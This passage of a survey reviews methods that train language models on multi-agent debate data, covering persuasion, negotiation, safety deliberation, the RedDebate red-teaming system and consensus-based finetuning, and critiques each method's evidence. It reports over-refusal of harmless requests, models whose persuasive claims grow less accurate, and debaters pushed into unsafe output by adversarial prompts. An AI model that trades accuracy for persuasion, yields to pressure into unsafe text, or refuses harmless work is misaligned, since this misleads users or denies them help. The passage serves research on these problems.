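The human study makes the gap between DebaTune and Vicuna look larger than it is. Raters judged 87 of 100 DebaTune statements good, against 40 of 100 from Vicuna. But each sample included every statement that GPT-4 had flagged as off-stance, about 73 for Vicuna and about 15 for DebaTune, with random unflagged statements making up the rest. The raters called 53 of Vicuna's statements bad and 11 of DebaTune's. Li, Chen and colleagues report that almost all the unflagged statements were fine, which implies failure rates over the full test set of roughly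 11% for Vicuna and 2% for DebaTune. The improvement is still large, and the raters confirmed about the same share of GPT-4's flags for both models.

### Whether stronger arguments are truer

Keeping to the requested stance is a weak measure of data quality. Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, did so 91% of the time but lost 157 of 160 quality comparisons with DebaTune, largely because it repeated the user's argument and added little. The measure may also penalise good advocacy, since a writer who raises a serious objection in order to answer it has to include opposing material. It also counts refusals and balanced replies as failures. LLaMA2 Chat 7B, which often gave one or the other, scored 31%. Whether such replies are failures depends on whether users should get one-sided text when they ask for it.

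Coverage is harder to assess because nobody counted how many distinct considerations the statements contained. Training on one, three or five arguments per side gave almost identical quality scores, and stance scores of 93%, 97% and 93%.

Nobody fact-checked the statements either. Accuracy is one of the four criteria GPT-4 uses to judge quality, but GPT-4 combines them into a single score. As in CoEvol, the agents run on one model and look nothing up, so an error they share can go unchallenged. An agent that loses a point still has to defend its side in the final statement. Fine-tuning Vicuna on the debate data raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 50.3 to 50.9, but that is very weak evidence about whether a statement on organ donation contains invented statistics.

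Evidence from human audiences suggests that more persuasive arguments can be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told the model to supply facts and evidence, and it moved opinions 27% more than a basic prompt. But the prompting and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

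The same study casts doubt on whether models become more persuasive by imitating persuasive arguments. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, the study's closest match to DebaTune's training, produced no significant gain in persuasion. Using a reward model to choose among at least 12 candidate replies added 2.3 percentage points. The study's models talked with people, with no opposing agent that might have caught false claims. DebaTune has an opposing agent but does not reward it for catching them, so I expect its data to be more forceful but not more accurate.

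By 2026 the models had become much stronger advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The systems argued assigned positions from a prompt alone, so frontier models may no longer need DebaTune's training to hold a stance. Much of their advantage came from writing more, which also leaves more claims to check. They averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and when they had to write at human length and speed, they only tied with coached debaters.

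### Rewarding agreement: Learning to Negotiate

DebaTune's agents stay opposed, while *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reach agreement. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from hospital triage to a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. In each negotiation, two agents receive opposed priorities from a list of 25 pairs, such as lowest cost and highest quality. Both agents run on Qwen3-14B, but only one learns, and the other is a frozen copy. They have up to seven turns to settle on a concrete plan, and GPT-4o-mini checks after each turn whether they have done so. The learning agent then writes up the result.

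GPT-4o-mini then scores the write-up from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scores 0. The model negotiates each dilemma eight times, and training compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a dialogue's text more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training applies only to the negotiation, not to the write-up. It took about 110 hours on one GPU.

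GPT-5.2 judged the models on 100 new dilemmas. With sampled responses, the trained model won 63% of decided comparisons on conflict resolution against the original model and 73% against a model trained for collective agency without negotiation. On collective agency, it roughly tied with that second model on dilemmas and won only 40% of comparisons on ordinary open-ended questions. During training, the share of negotiations that reached agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. Agreement also came sooner, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean premature compromise.

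They did not test the negotiation separately from the dilemmas, the opposed priorities or the reinforcement learning. The single-agent model had also trained on different questions, so its defeat does not show that negotiating helped.

The reward is also unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 dialogues with the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini for only 28, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that only the ranking matters for training, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-5.2's average scores for dialogues that GPT-4o-mini scored 4 and 5 differed by just 0.16 points, and most of the training scores were between 4 and 5.

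One printed comparison shows how inconsistent such judgments can be. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards voluntary disclosure, and the original model recommends disclosure through a legal intermediary. The judge prefers the trained model's answer and faults the original model's for promising to ensure exoneration, though both answers make that promise.

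### Deliberation and debate as safety data

Safety training can at least start from written rules. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) give two agents five policies on matters such as fraud and physical harm. The agents take turns correcting and extending draft reasoning about how to answer a risky request, until they agree or run out of turns. A third agent removes repetition and anything that conflicts with the policies. The agents cooperate, so this is deliberation more than debate.

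Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on this reasoning, mixed with general examples, raised its share of safe replies to real-world unsafe prompts from 31% to 86%, while safe answers without reasoning raised it only to 33.5%. Reasoning written by a single model achieved comparable safety, but the model trained on deliberation refused fewer harmless requests. The training also reduced general ability. Qwen2.5-7B, which was already fairly safe, fell from 75.8% to 60.5% on a knowledge test.

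*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to find failures that a model can learn from. Three agents discuss a prompt designed to elicit unsafe output for three rounds. In the best version, a fourth agent questions their reasoning. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labels every response, and if any is unsafe, another model writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The system mostly works without training, by adding relevant lessons to later prompts, but two variants also fine-tune the debaters on the accumulated lessons rather than on the debate itself.

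The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for two trios of small open models.

| Method | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Self-revision without guidance | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Self-critique using human-written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 |
| Debate, with lessons added to prompts | 15.2 | 6.4 |
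| Debate, with fine-tuning on lessons | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Debate, with both | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Debate alone beats unguided revision but does worse than self-critique with written rules, although it wins on CoSafe, a second benchmark built from conversations. The lessons account for much of the improvement on HarmBench. Fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe responses from 28.6% to 2.6% but left Phi-3.5-mini's at 21.6%. LlamaGuard both triggers the lessons and scores the results, so the models may partly be learning what it classes as safe, though Asad and colleagues found it reliable when they checked a sample against human labels.

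Debate also made some responses less safe. Models that began with a brief, cautious reply sometimes produced unsafe text after other agents pressed them. A system that learns from failures can use these lapses. Ending each debate as soon as every agent gave a safe response cut model calls by 46%, but the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8% with lessons from these shorter debates in the prompts.

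## Separate models trained as generators and critics: multiagent finetuning

Researchers can more easily test whether debate data makes a model more accurate when questions have one correct answer than when they concern contested opinions. DebateGPT, an early system from 2024, uses debate only to make training data. Its agents debate to produce better answers, and a single model trains on those answers and responds alone.

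*ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied DebateGPT's method to three small models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 2B, and measured their accuracy on five sets of factual and reasoning questions after five rounds of debate. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and question set, DebateGPT's training raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points over untrained models that debated, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 1.2. The largest gain was 5.3 points, for Gemma-2 on reading comprehension, and one combination showed no gain. DebaTune's method, which was not meant for such questions, made almost no difference on average.

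This test does not suit DebateGPT well, because DebateGPT trains a model to answer alone. Estornell and colleagues similarly explain the small gains by saying that the training improves a model's own answer but does little to improve how it uses other agents' comments. In multiagent finetuning, published in January 2025, Subramaniam and colleagues instead train every participant in the debate, and the trained participants still debate when answering questions.

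### Six models from one

Multiagent finetuning turns one base model into three generators, which write first answers, and three critics, which revise them. Each critic writes a complete answer of its own, unlike CoEvol's critical debater.

1. Each generator answers the problem independently.
2. For each agent, a summary condenses the other agents' answers.
3. In the second round, each critic takes over from one generator. It reads that generator's answer and the summary, and writes a new answer.
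4. The majority answer among the critics becomes the consensus label.
5. A program compares every answer with the label and sorts the text into six datasets, one for each model.
6. Each model trains on its own dataset. The trained models can then debate the same problems again and produce the data for another iteration.

Let $x$ be a problem, $y_{1,n}$ and $y_{2,n}$ the responses of agent $n$ in the two rounds, and $\hat{y}$ the consensus label. Generator $n$ trains on its first-round responses that reach the majority answer:

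$$D^{\text{gen}}_n = \{(x,\ y_{1,n}) : y_{1,n} = \hat{y}\}$$

Critic $n$ trains on both responses in order, provided the second one reaches the majority answer. These sequences come in two kinds. In a corrected sequence, the first response disagreed with the label, and in a kept sequence it already agreed. A setting $w$ fixes the proportions:

$$D^{\text{critic}}_n = w\,D^{\text{corrected}}_n + (1-w)\,D^{\text{kept}}_n$$

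With $w = 0$, a critic would train only on cases where the first answer needed no change, and might learn to repeat whatever it receives. A higher $w$ gives it more examples in which the first answer had to change.

All six models start as identical copies, so the three generators' first datasets differ only because random sampling leads the copies to solve some problems differently. Training each generator on its own answers is meant to make these chance differences last.

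### One problem through the algorithm

Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108, which is 9. The table uses their problem, but the answers in it are invented.

| Agent | First round | Second round | Text for the generator | Text for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, by repeated division | 9 | The problem and the first answer | The problem and both answers, as a kept sequence |
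| 2 | 3, after noticing only one shared factor of 3 | 9 | None | The problem and both answers, as a corrected sequence |
| 3 | 9, by listing prime factors | 3, after adopting agent 2's mistake | The problem and the first answer | None |

The critics vote 9, 9 and 3, so the label is 9. Agents 1 and 3 both began with the right answer but used different methods, and each generator is trained only on its own method. Generator 1 trains on repeated division and generator 3 on prime factors. A single model trained on all the matching answers would train on both methods.

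If agent 2 had kept its first answer, two of the three critics would have voted for 3, and the label would have been wrong. Generator 2 would have trained on its own mistake, and critic 3 would have trained on agent 3's change from 9 to 3 as an example of a successful correction.

Wrong labels were probably common. Before any training, debate solved 55.7% of the harder mathematics problems in the test with GPT-3.5, and 18.2% with Mistral 7B. If the training problems were about as hard, more than 200 of GPT-3.5's 500 labels were wrong, and about 400 of Mistral's. The share of wrong training examples would be lower, because agents often make different mistakes, so fewer of their wrong answers match the vote. Wrong answers may well have outnumbered right ones in Mistral's data, yet Mistral improved. It may have learned, in part, how to lay out a solution and state an answer that the scoring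 program could read. *MALT*, a related method that trains separate models to generate, verify and refine, avoids the problem by grading final outputs against known answers.

### Accuracy after one iteration

Subramaniam and colleagues drew 500 problems for training and 500 for testing from each of three sources: GSM8K, the three easiest levels of MATH, and generated arithmetic expressions with six numbers. The base models were GPT-3.5, Phi-3 4B, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, all now far weaker than the best current models.

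The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved, with standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary across random draws of problems. "Trained" means trained on answers that matched the consensus label.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Trained, alone | Untrained, debating | One trained model, debating | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 ± 2.3 | 48.9 ± 2.2 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 56.8 ± 2.2 | 60.6 ± 2.2 |
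| Phi-3 | 45.6 ± 2.1 | 50.2 ± 2.2 | 53.4 ± 2.3 | 56.8 ± 2.2 | 58.8 ± 2.2 |
| Mistral | 16.6 ± 1.2 | 17.2 ± 1.5 | 18.2 ± 1.4 | 19.2 ± 1.7 | 22.5 ± 1.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | 46.8 ± 2.2 | 48.8 ± 2.2 | 51.6 ± 2.2 | 52.4 ± 2.2 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |

The full method beat untrained debate by 4.3 to 5.8 points. If we treat the scores as independent, each margin is only 1.6 to 1.9 times its standard error, so none would be convincing alone. But all four margins favor the full method and are similar in size, which is hard to attribute to chance.

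The claim that the trained agents generalise to new kinds of problem has less support. Mistral agents trained on MATH scored 54% on GSM8K, compared with 51% for untrained debate, but this test had only 100 questions and a standard error of about five points. The untrained model scored 44% on those 100 questions and 35.6% on the main set of 500, which suggests how inaccurate a score from a small sample can be.

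### What the data contributes without a debate

The score of a trained model answering alone matters most for using debate as a source of training data, and on MATH it is disappointing. Training on debate data raised GPT-3.5's score by about 2 points, well within the margin of error, while letting untrained copies debate raised it by 9. Averaged over the four models, the full method gained 10.9 points over the untrained model. The trained model alone gained 2.3 points, about a fifth of that, and untrained debate gained 5.8.

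On GSM8K, the data did much more.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Trained, alone | Untrained, debating | One trained model, debating | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 75.0 ± 1.9 | 83.3 ± 1.2 | 83.6 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3 | 81.2 ± 1.7 | 83.6 ± 1.7 | 84.4 ± 1.6 | 86.8 ± 1.5 | 88.6 ± 1.4 |
| Mistral | 35.6 ± 1.9 | 51.2 ± 2.2 | 52.6 ± 1.3 | 55.0 ± 2.2 | 58.4 ± 2.1 |
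| LLaMA-3 | 75.0 ± 1.9 | 81.6 ± 1.7 | 78.4 ± 1.4 | 84.4 ± 1.6 | 88.6 ± 1.8 |

Mistral gained 15.6 points from training on the data alone and came within 1.4 points of debate between untrained copies. LLaMA-3, trained and answering alone, outscored its untrained copies debating. On average, the trained model alone achieved 45% of the full method's gain here, though GPT-3.5 again gained nothing from training alone. On the arithmetic expressions, the share was about a third.

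Debate produces more correct labels on easier problems, which could explain why the gains differed between the two tests but not why they differed between models. GPT-3.5 had some of the most accurate labels on GSM8K, at about 83%, and gained nothing, while Mistral's were right only about half the time and it gained the most. Perhaps Mistral, as the weakest model, had the most to learn about writing out a solution in steps, which GPT-3.5 already did well, but the experiments did not test this.

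The Majority FT baseline helps to show whether debate improved the training data. It trains a model on independent answers that match a majority vote, with no debate, and then takes a vote among several answers from the trained model. On GSM8K, all three open models did better with debate data and a single answer than with the baseline. The scores were 51.2% against 44.6% for Mistral, 81.6% against 77.2% for LLaMA-3, and 83.6% against 82.2% for Phi-3. Because the final vote gives the baseline an advantage, this is fairly good evidence that debate produced better training text for these models. On MATH, though, only Phi-3 did better with debate data, and GPT-3.5 did better with the baseline on both tests.

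The comparison with STaR also makes the full method look better than it should. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own solutions after checking them against known answers, and gives the model the answer as a hint when it fails. Subramaniam and colleagues stress that their method beats STaR without access to known answers. But they let six models debate at test time, whereas STaR produces one model. When each method uses a single model answering alone, STaR scores higher on MATH with all three base models they tested it on, by 53.0% to 48.9% with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, STaR scores higher with GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 but lower with Mistral.

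### Whether the critics need their own training

When Subramaniam and colleagues removed the critics and trained only the generators, MATH scores fell by 2.2 points (Phi-3) to 9.8 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 then scored lower than they had in debate without training. One possible reason is that generators learn to give a confident first answer, which helps little in weighing other agents' answers. The drop below untrained debate may also be noise, since the standard error on each score is above two points.

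Removing the summaries lowered scores by about as much. When agents read one another's full answers instead, MATH scores fell by 8.9 points with GPT-3.5 and by 5.2 points on average across the four models. The full method beats untrained debate by 5.1 points on average, so changing what the agents read mattered about as much as all the training.

*ACC-Debate* offers a second test of separate training, with a different division of labour. An actor answers, a critic only comments, and the actor then revises. Estornell and colleagues train both on preference pairs, which they build by interfering with debates. At some point in a debate, they tell an agent the correct answer and ask for a response that supports it. They then estimate how often the debate ends correctly from there, by continuing it, and compare this with the agent's ordinary response:

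$$\Delta = r(\text{guided response}) - r(\text{ordinary response})$$

Here $r$ is the estimated probability that the actor's final answer is right. If $\Delta$ is above a threshold, the guided response is paired with the ordinary response and labelled the better of the two. The method also steers agents towards a wrong answer. If that lowers the probability enough, the ordinary response is labelled better than the steered one. The critic thus learns from how its comment affects the final answer, while a critic in multiagent finetuning learns to agree with the vote. The method requires a known answer for every training question.

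Estornell and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained partner. I averaged their results over the same three models and five tests as before.

| Which agents have training | Average accuracy | Gain over untrained debate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, in an ordinary debate | 71.9% | |
| Critic only | 74.2% | 2.3 points |
| Actor only | 75.1% | 3.1 points |
| Both | 75.6% | 3.7 points |

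Training the critic improves accuracy, but only by about half a point once the actor has been trained. The change in the critic's behaviour is easier to see. Untrained critics tended to approve wrong answers, and training made them disagree more often and in more detail. This fits Du and colleagues' suspicion that chat models are too agreeable.

### Repeated training and the loss of diversity

Subramaniam and colleagues designed their method mainly to keep improving accuracy over several iterations. On MATH, five iterations raised Phi-3 from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. When they repeatedly trained a single model instead, its accuracy stopped rising after the first iteration and then fell. They suggest that the model overfits to its own responses and settles on a small range of them.

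Voting can narrow a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If three independent samples vote and the program keeps only those that match the majority, about 81% of the kept samples will be A. If training makes the model reproduce that proportion, the next iteration's data will be 92% A, and the one after that 99%. This happens whether A is right or wrong. Real training does not copy proportions so exactly, and a debate adds its own pressure to agree, since the final answers often resemble one another in style and method as well as in result.

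The narrowing also harms the next debate. *Multi-LLM Debate* gives a theoretical argument that when models or their responses are similar, the debate converges to the majority opinion. The agents then have little to correct in one another's work, and the consensus label is no more informative than a vote on their first answers.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity in two ways on MATH:

- They had one critic assign a probability to the responses of the other critics and took the negative logarithm. A higher value means that the critic would have been less likely to write what the others wrote.
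- They converted responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measured how much these differed.

With separate training, the first measure rose over the iterations and the second stayed about level, whereas diversity fell sharply with a single model. The gap between the two methods is partly built into the first measure, because agents in the single-model version are copies of one another, and a model tends to assign high probability to its copies' text. The trend over the iterations is therefore better evidence than the gap. Even so, a critic may assign low probability to another critic's response because of its wording, even when the mathematics is the same.

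Accuracy and diversity rose together for Phi-3 and Mistral, which Subramaniam and colleagues take as a sign that diversity helps. But both rose with each iteration of training, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. A more useful finding is that two sources of variety that need less compute did worse than separate training: raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, and giving copies of one model different identification numbers. So either variety has to come from a better source than random noise, or separate training must also help in some other way.

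### The price of keeping six models

Each iteration fine-tunes six models, so five iterations take 30 training runs. Answering a question then takes six full responses plus the summaries, while the Majority FT baseline needs only three responses. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes substantially more resources to train and use than single-model fine-tuning. For the open models, they used four A100 or four H100 GPUs, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. The models took up 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory, and inference ran for 12 to 24 hours, or 48 to 96 GPU-hours if all four GPUs were busy throughout.

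They suggest having the models share some of their weights, storing the weights at lower precision, or distilling the whole debate into a single model. Their own results show that distillation is not straightforward, since fine-tuning one model on answers that match the vote is a basic form of it and preserved little of the benefit on MATH. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) is motivated by the same concern about resource use and examines whether a single model can learn more from the record of the debate. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

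## Agreement as the training signal: MACA and Debate, Train, Evolve

Multiagent finetuning uses the majority answer to sort text for six separate models. Two systems from 2025 rely on agreement more directly, by training the model towards whatever most agents concluded. They use no role prompts and no answer key.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Columbia University introduced Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) in *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models* (2025). They revised the paper in early 2026 and renamed it *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues at Virginia Tech presented the second system, *Debate, Train, Evolve*, at EMNLP in November 2025. Both teams trained small open models that are far weaker than the best current ones.

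### How three answers become a label

A MACA debate follows Du and colleagues' basic procedure, with three clones of one model and two rounds. The prompts ask each clone to summarise its reasoning in bullet points and put the final answer in a box. A program takes the majority among the three final answers as the consensus label. If all three differ, it picks one at random.

Final responses that match the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. A response that breaks off early or puts its answer in the wrong format can't match the label, so it goes in the minority group.

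In one debate printed in the MACA paper, the clones work out the price of an $80 jacket and $50 trousers after a 20% discount. Their first answers are $156, $104 and $74. After reading one another's work, all three give the correct answer, $104. But MACA trains only on final responses, and DPO needs a minority response to contrast with the majority, so DPO cannot use this debate even though it corrected two wrong answers. Samanta and colleagues got a usable contrast from 70.5% of a sample of 742 problems.

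### Four ways to train on the split

Samanta and colleagues compare four training methods. The last column shows what each one takes from a debate that ends two to one.

| Method | What the model learns from | From a two-to-one split |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (ordinary fine-tuning) | Majority responses only | Two examples to copy |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | The label only; the model writes eight new responses and gets a reward of 1 for each match | One answer to check against |
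| DPO (preference pairs) | Every pairing of a majority response with a minority response | Two pairs |
| KTO (separate labels) | Each response, marked good or bad without a partner | Two good responses, one bad |

KTO suits lopsided data, because it can use a majority response even when there is no minority response to pair with it. In the DPO loss, the majority response takes the place of the better one and the minority response that of the worse:

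$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_{\text{majority}} - g_{\text{minority}})}\right)$$

Here $g$ again measures how much more likely training has made each response, and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. In MACA's standard version, the prompt includes the other clones' first-round responses.

At the start, both values of $g$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises $g_{\text{majority}}$ to 5 and lowers $g_{\text{minority}}$ to −15. The gap is then 20, $\beta$ scales it down to 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. Over a 200-token response, a gap of 20 is only 0.1 per token. The loss does not depend on whether the majority response is correct.

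### Why contrast beat imitation

For each test, Samanta and colleagues trained on 1,500 questions and tested on 500 others. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest and smallest of their four models. The scores for answering alone are averages of three runs, and the debate scores come from one run.

| Model and test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
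| Llama-8B alone, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B alone, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-8B debating, MATH | 32.8 | 33.4 | 44.8 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-8B debating, GSM8K | 74.0 | 65.2 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2B alone, MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-2B alone, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-2B debating, MATH | 32.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
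| Qwen-2B debating, GSM8K | 49.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 57.0 |

Averaged over three runs, Llama-8B's debate score on MATH was 34.1% after imitation and 59.7% after preference learning with DPO. But when Phi-4B answered MATH questions alone, DPO left its score unchanged and GRPO raised it by about three points.

Imitating the majority responses teaches the model little, because it generated them itself and already finds them fairly likely. Imitation also doesn't show the model what to avoid, whereas DPO and KTO also use the minority responses. During training, the probability of those responses fell sharply while that of the majority responses stayed level or rose slightly, so the model mostly learned to avoid bad responses.

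Many of those bad responses were unfinished. After DPO, the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. A model can learn from the contrast between good and bad responses to write shorter solutions and box its answer, even if its mathematics doesn't improve.

### What the answer limit does to the scores

Samanta and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens, roughly 190 words, and stored each model weight in 4 bits. Both choices saved compute but lowered the untrained models' scores. The token limit cut off 83% of the untrained Qwen-2B's answers on MATH.

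They also tested models trained under the 256-token limit with 512 tokens. These models had trained on three mathematics sets combined.

| Model and test | Token limit | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 256 | 10.4 | 22.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 512 | 32.8 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 256 | 27.0 | 54.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 512 | 47.4 | 72.0 | 24.6 |
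| Llama-3B, MATH | 256 | 32.0 | 53.2 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 512 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 256 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 512 | 76.8 | 76.6 | −0.2 |

The weaker model keeps its gains, while the stronger one loses most of them. On MATH, doubling the limit helped the untrained Llama-3B more than training did.

Samanta and colleagues estimate that better reasoning accounts for 69 to 100% of each gain, and that finishing more answers accounts for the rest. They attribute none of Qwen-2B's gain on GSM8K to finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same model, before training, scores 20 points higher when it is allowed longer answers.

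Three further tests used full-precision weights and allowed up to 2,048 tokens, enough for every response to finish. Qwen-2B rose from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH. Llama-3B rose from 45.1% to 60.9% on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. These results are the best evidence that MACA does more than train models to fit their answers within a short token limit, although some of the gain may still come from putting the answer in the box.

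The claim that the training generalises to science is much weaker. After training on mathematics, Qwen-2B rose from 0.4% to 16.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Both scores mainly reflect how often the model produced a readable answer. Even with 512 tokens, both trained models stayed just below 24%.

### Debate labels against a simple vote

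MACA could get its labels with less compute by taking a majority vote on the first round and skipping the second. Samanta and colleagues tested this with both GRPO and DPO. The table gives the accuracy of each model answering alone, again under the 256-token limit. The untrained scores differ from those above, by as much as 13 points for Llama-8B on MATH, so only comparisons within a table are reliable.

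| Model and test | Untrained | First-round vote, GRPO | First-round vote, DPO | Debate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
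| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

When both methods use DPO, training on debate data beats training on voting data in all eight comparisons, by an average of 11 points on MATH and 4 on GSM8K. This is the most direct evidence so far that a debate can supply better training data than a vote. Adding the other clones' text to the training prompt explains little of the advantage. In a separate ablation, training with that text barely changed the models' average scores when they answered alone and added about one point when they debated.

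However, two features of the test favour debate. The debate generates six responses per question and the first-round vote only three, so a fairer comparison would use a vote among six. The token limit also favours debate, because a clone that ran out of space in its first answer can start its second from the others' working. This may be why the untrained Qwen-2B scored 7.7% on MATH when answering alone and 32.4% after a debate. Samanta and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with longer answers.

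The same limit may help explain why training on consensus labels worked as well as training on true answers. With DPO, the models averaged 51.5% over the eight combinations when trained on consensus labels and 49.1% when trained on true answers. If much of the training teaches a model to finish its answer, a complete but wrong response is still a useful example when paired with one that breaks off.

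Debate DPO took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours per model, compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for first-round DPO and 2.2 to 7.7 for first-round GRPO. Even the shortest debate DPO run used more GPU-hours than the longest first-round DPO run, although Samanta and colleagues call the two comparable. All of these runs are small. The clones share one base model and each adds only a small set of trained weights, so MACA needs less memory than six full models would.

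### Debate, Train, Evolve

Srivastava and colleagues found that small models in debates often dropped a correct answer and copied another agent's wrong one, or preferred whichever explanation was longer. To address this, they used a Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt to ask each agent to look for errors in its own solution and in the others', then defend its answer, correct it, or explain why it agrees with another agent. According to the method section, an agent must criticise exactly two other solutions and may change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning, but the printed prompt contains neither rule.

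The prompt still cut the measured rate of unreasoned copying from 0.28 to 0.13 on GSM-Plus, a harder set of altered GSM8K problems. Averaged over eight models, it raised three-agent accuracy by 3.7 points on GSM-Plus and 1.9 points on GSM8K.

A debate stops as soon as all agents agree, and otherwise goes to a vote after a fixed number of rounds. A program then condenses the record, keeping steps that several agents used or that introduce new algebra. Training uses GRPO, with this reward for a new response $y$:

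$$r = 2\,[\text{answer matches the label}] + 0.5\,[\text{correct format}] + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens. The last term is 0.18 for a 120-token response and 0.07 for a 240-token one, so a matching answer always outweighs brevity. Srivastava and colleagues describe the model as learning from debate traces, but the published reward includes only the debate's final answer, not the condensed reasoning.

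"Debate, Train, Evolve" used six models for debate and training: Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion. After one round of training, their accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 8.9 on GSM-Plus. The GSM-Plus gain needs correcting, and an appendix provides the data to do so. It shows that pairs of agents scored well above the "original" model when both ran deterministically, even though they gave the same answers and had almost nothing to debate.

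| Model on GSM-Plus | Original | Deterministic pair | Three-agent debate | Trained, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-3B | 61.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 71.8 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |

About five points of each gain must therefore come from something other than debate or training, perhaps the prompt or the sampling settings. Relative to the deterministic pair, training adds 8.6 points for Qwen-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen-3B and 1.1 for Qwen-7B. The score for Qwen-14B is doubtful, because the best of the six training runs in the appendix reached only 75.9%.

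Those six runs per model used different training lengths and sampling temperatures, and the headline scores mostly match the best run's. On GSM8K, only 17 of the 36 runs beat the original model. Three collapsed, with Llama-3B falling to about 3% twice and Llama-8B to 0.15% once. A developer who could not compare the runs on a test with known answers might easily pick a bad one.

Imitation again did worst, but unlike in MACA, GRPO beat DPO. On GSM-Plus, it led by about five points for each of the three Qwen models tested, while imitation made two of them worse than they were before training. One reason may be that GRPO keeps scoring new responses as the model changes, while DPO keeps using the same pairs. The settings differ too much from MACA's to show which method suits debate data better in general.

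### Repeated rounds

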